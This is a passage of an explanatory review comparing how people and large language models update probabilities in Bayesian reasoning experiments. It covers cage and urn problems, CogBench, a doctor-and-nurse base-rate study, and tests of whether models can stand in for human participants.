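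Kovach and colleagues allowed for the possibility that participants who stated extreme probabilities really held less extreme ones, and their non-Bayesian rules still predicted the answers better than a flexible version of Grether's formula. Half the participants also received figures for the assistant's accuracy and for how often it gave each recommendation in each state. The same patterns appeared in both halves, so giving people exact numbers did not make them update like Bayesians.

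### Models in the same experiments

Mu and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT two cage problems that students had faced. The first, which El-Gamal and Grether had run in Wisconsin, was a variant of the California design with seven balls instead of six and a different mix in each cage. The second, by Holt and Smith, was more difficult and asked for the probability of cage A. People's efficiency was above 96% in both. GPT-3.5 scored 12.1% below people in the Wisconsin task and 21.9% below them in Holt and Smith's. GPT-4 was about level with people, GPT-4o was 1% better in the Wisconsin task and 3.5% better in Holt and Smith's, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was close to perfect.

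The models' written answers show where the errors came from. GPT-3.5 often left out the prior. GPT-4 usually tried to apply Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o mostly got the algebra right too. The models therefore moved toward Bayesian answers without becoming more like the students, about half of whom persistently gave the sample too much weight.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, found the opposite bias. It tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which have since been superseded. In one experiment, an urn task where a wheel of fortune sets the prior, the seven best-known models gave much more weight to priors than to observations. People typically underweight both.

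The difference from GPT-3.5, which neglected the prior, is probably due partly to the response format. Models in CogBench completed a prompt with their answer, whereas Mu and colleagues collected step-by-step reasoning. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that asking models to reason first improved their probabilistic judgements. The weight a model is measured to place on the prior may therefore apply only to the format tested.

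*CogBench* also shows that a model can be accurate without resembling people. All seven models did well on the urn task, but none behaved like people on most of the benchmark's behavioural measures. For a researcher who wants to use a model in place of human participants, how it weights the prior and the evidence matters more than how accurate it is.

### A doctor, a nurse and a ceiling

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* repeats a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants state the probability that the man is the doctor, learn that the man (or the woman) recently performed surgery, and state the probability again. They also estimate what percentage of doctors and nurses of that sex perform surgery. The comparison used 294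 people and 840 model conversations.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the man is the doctor, and that 30% of male doctors and 1% of male nurses perform surgery. If they learn that the man has performed surgery, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the posterior is 98%. But in 99% to 100% of conversations, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was exactly 0%. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and the posterior is 100% for any prior above zero.

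Because of this ceiling, the models' near-perfect scores don't show how they use base rates. A model that ignored its prior would give the same answer as one that used it correctly. People's answers were also close to Bayesian, with slight deviations. Cao and colleagues had also used CPR as evidence, which would test models better because nurses perform CPR too, so the prior would still matter.

The order of the questions revealed an inconsistency in Claude's answers. When Claude estimated the percentages first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 95%, which contradicts its later estimate that no nurses perform surgery. Order also affected people, but less. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the effect of order was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude.

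Other experiments in the paper asked models to judge a person who gives the Bayesian answer, for example that a surgeon is more likely to be a man. Cao and colleagues had found that people condemn such a person as unintelligent and immoral, although they reason the same way themselves. The models did this even more than people did. When researchers use one model to grade another's updating, the grade may therefore partly reflect whether the conclusion is socially acceptable.

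### Models in place of human subjects

The table compares the human findings with tests on models. "None" means that no published experiment appears to have run the same test.

| Finding in people | Test on models with numbers | Test on models with words |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between urns are noisy but roughly Bayesian | Up to o1, which was almost perfect | None |
| People overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones | Only in part, with models from 2024 and 2025 | None |
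| Verbal posteriors are about as accurate as numerical ones | Numerical posteriors only, including current open models | None |
| People give less weight to a vague prior or a vague signal | Does not apply | Only with both vague at once, on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |
| People average two numerical forecasts but add up two verbal ones | None | None |
| People stop moving once they agree with a recommendation | None | None |
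| People use their own base rates for doctors and nurses | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ceiling effect | None |

The partial test in the second row is the conformity experiment, where models treated signals of 55% to 70% accuracy as more alike than they were. This resembles the human pattern, but the experiment didn't include very strong signals, and it used a different story for each accuracy level.

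For problems with exact numbers, current reasoning models are poor substitutes for people because they are too accurate. A researcher who gave one the doctor's 15% problem would probably get 41% every time and conclude that base-rate neglect is not a concern. With reasoning turned off, models make errors again, but not necessarily the ones people make. In the protein example, Gemma-4-31B without reasoning gave a strong signal about 0.17 of its proper weight, while the curve fitted to people predicts that they would give a signal of that strength about 0.7.

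Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, directly tested whether models can stand in for people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on the topic and then rated their agreement again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from the person's first rating, demographic details, personality traits and the same comments.

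Five of the six models showed no significant average tilt towards agreement or disagreement. Their errors for individual people were larger, from 0.64 of a point for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.68 and GPT-5.2 by 0.73, so a better general model was not always a better substitute for people.

The models changed their simulated ratings more often than people did, but tended to change them by smaller amounts. Most models predicted too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones, and none could predict which comments people would find convincing. People disagreed with one another about the comments much more than the models did.

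The experiment doesn't show whether the people or the models were closer to Bayes' rule, because nobody knows how much a Reddit comment should change a view on penalty shootouts. A Bayesian would move at least slightly after any informative comment, so the models' frequent small changes could be the more Bayesian pattern. But Pohl and colleagues asked the models to imitate particular people, so the answers are predictions about those people rather than the models' own beliefs. The study also presented evidence only in words, so it doesn't show how the models would have responded to the same evidence in numbers.

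The predictions depended heavily on the real first ratings. When the models had to guess a person's first rating from demographic details and personality, they got it wrong, and their second ratings were wrong too. This is a serious problem for simulations of social networks, in which each round starts from the beliefs the models produced in the last one. Even if the simulation starts from real survey answers, errors can build up, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift.

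A researcher can also tell a model which bias to imitate. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, large models followed Grether's formula and several other rules when the prompt supplied the parameters, and their beliefs moved in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount. A researcher could use this kind of simulation to calculate how a jury would vote if every juror gave the prior half its proper weight. The weight that real jurors give the prior would still have to come from experiments on people, because it is an input to the simulation. That weight is hard to supply for a prior given in words, because Chan and colleagues made their priors vague by flashing a grid, and people may treat a phrase differently.
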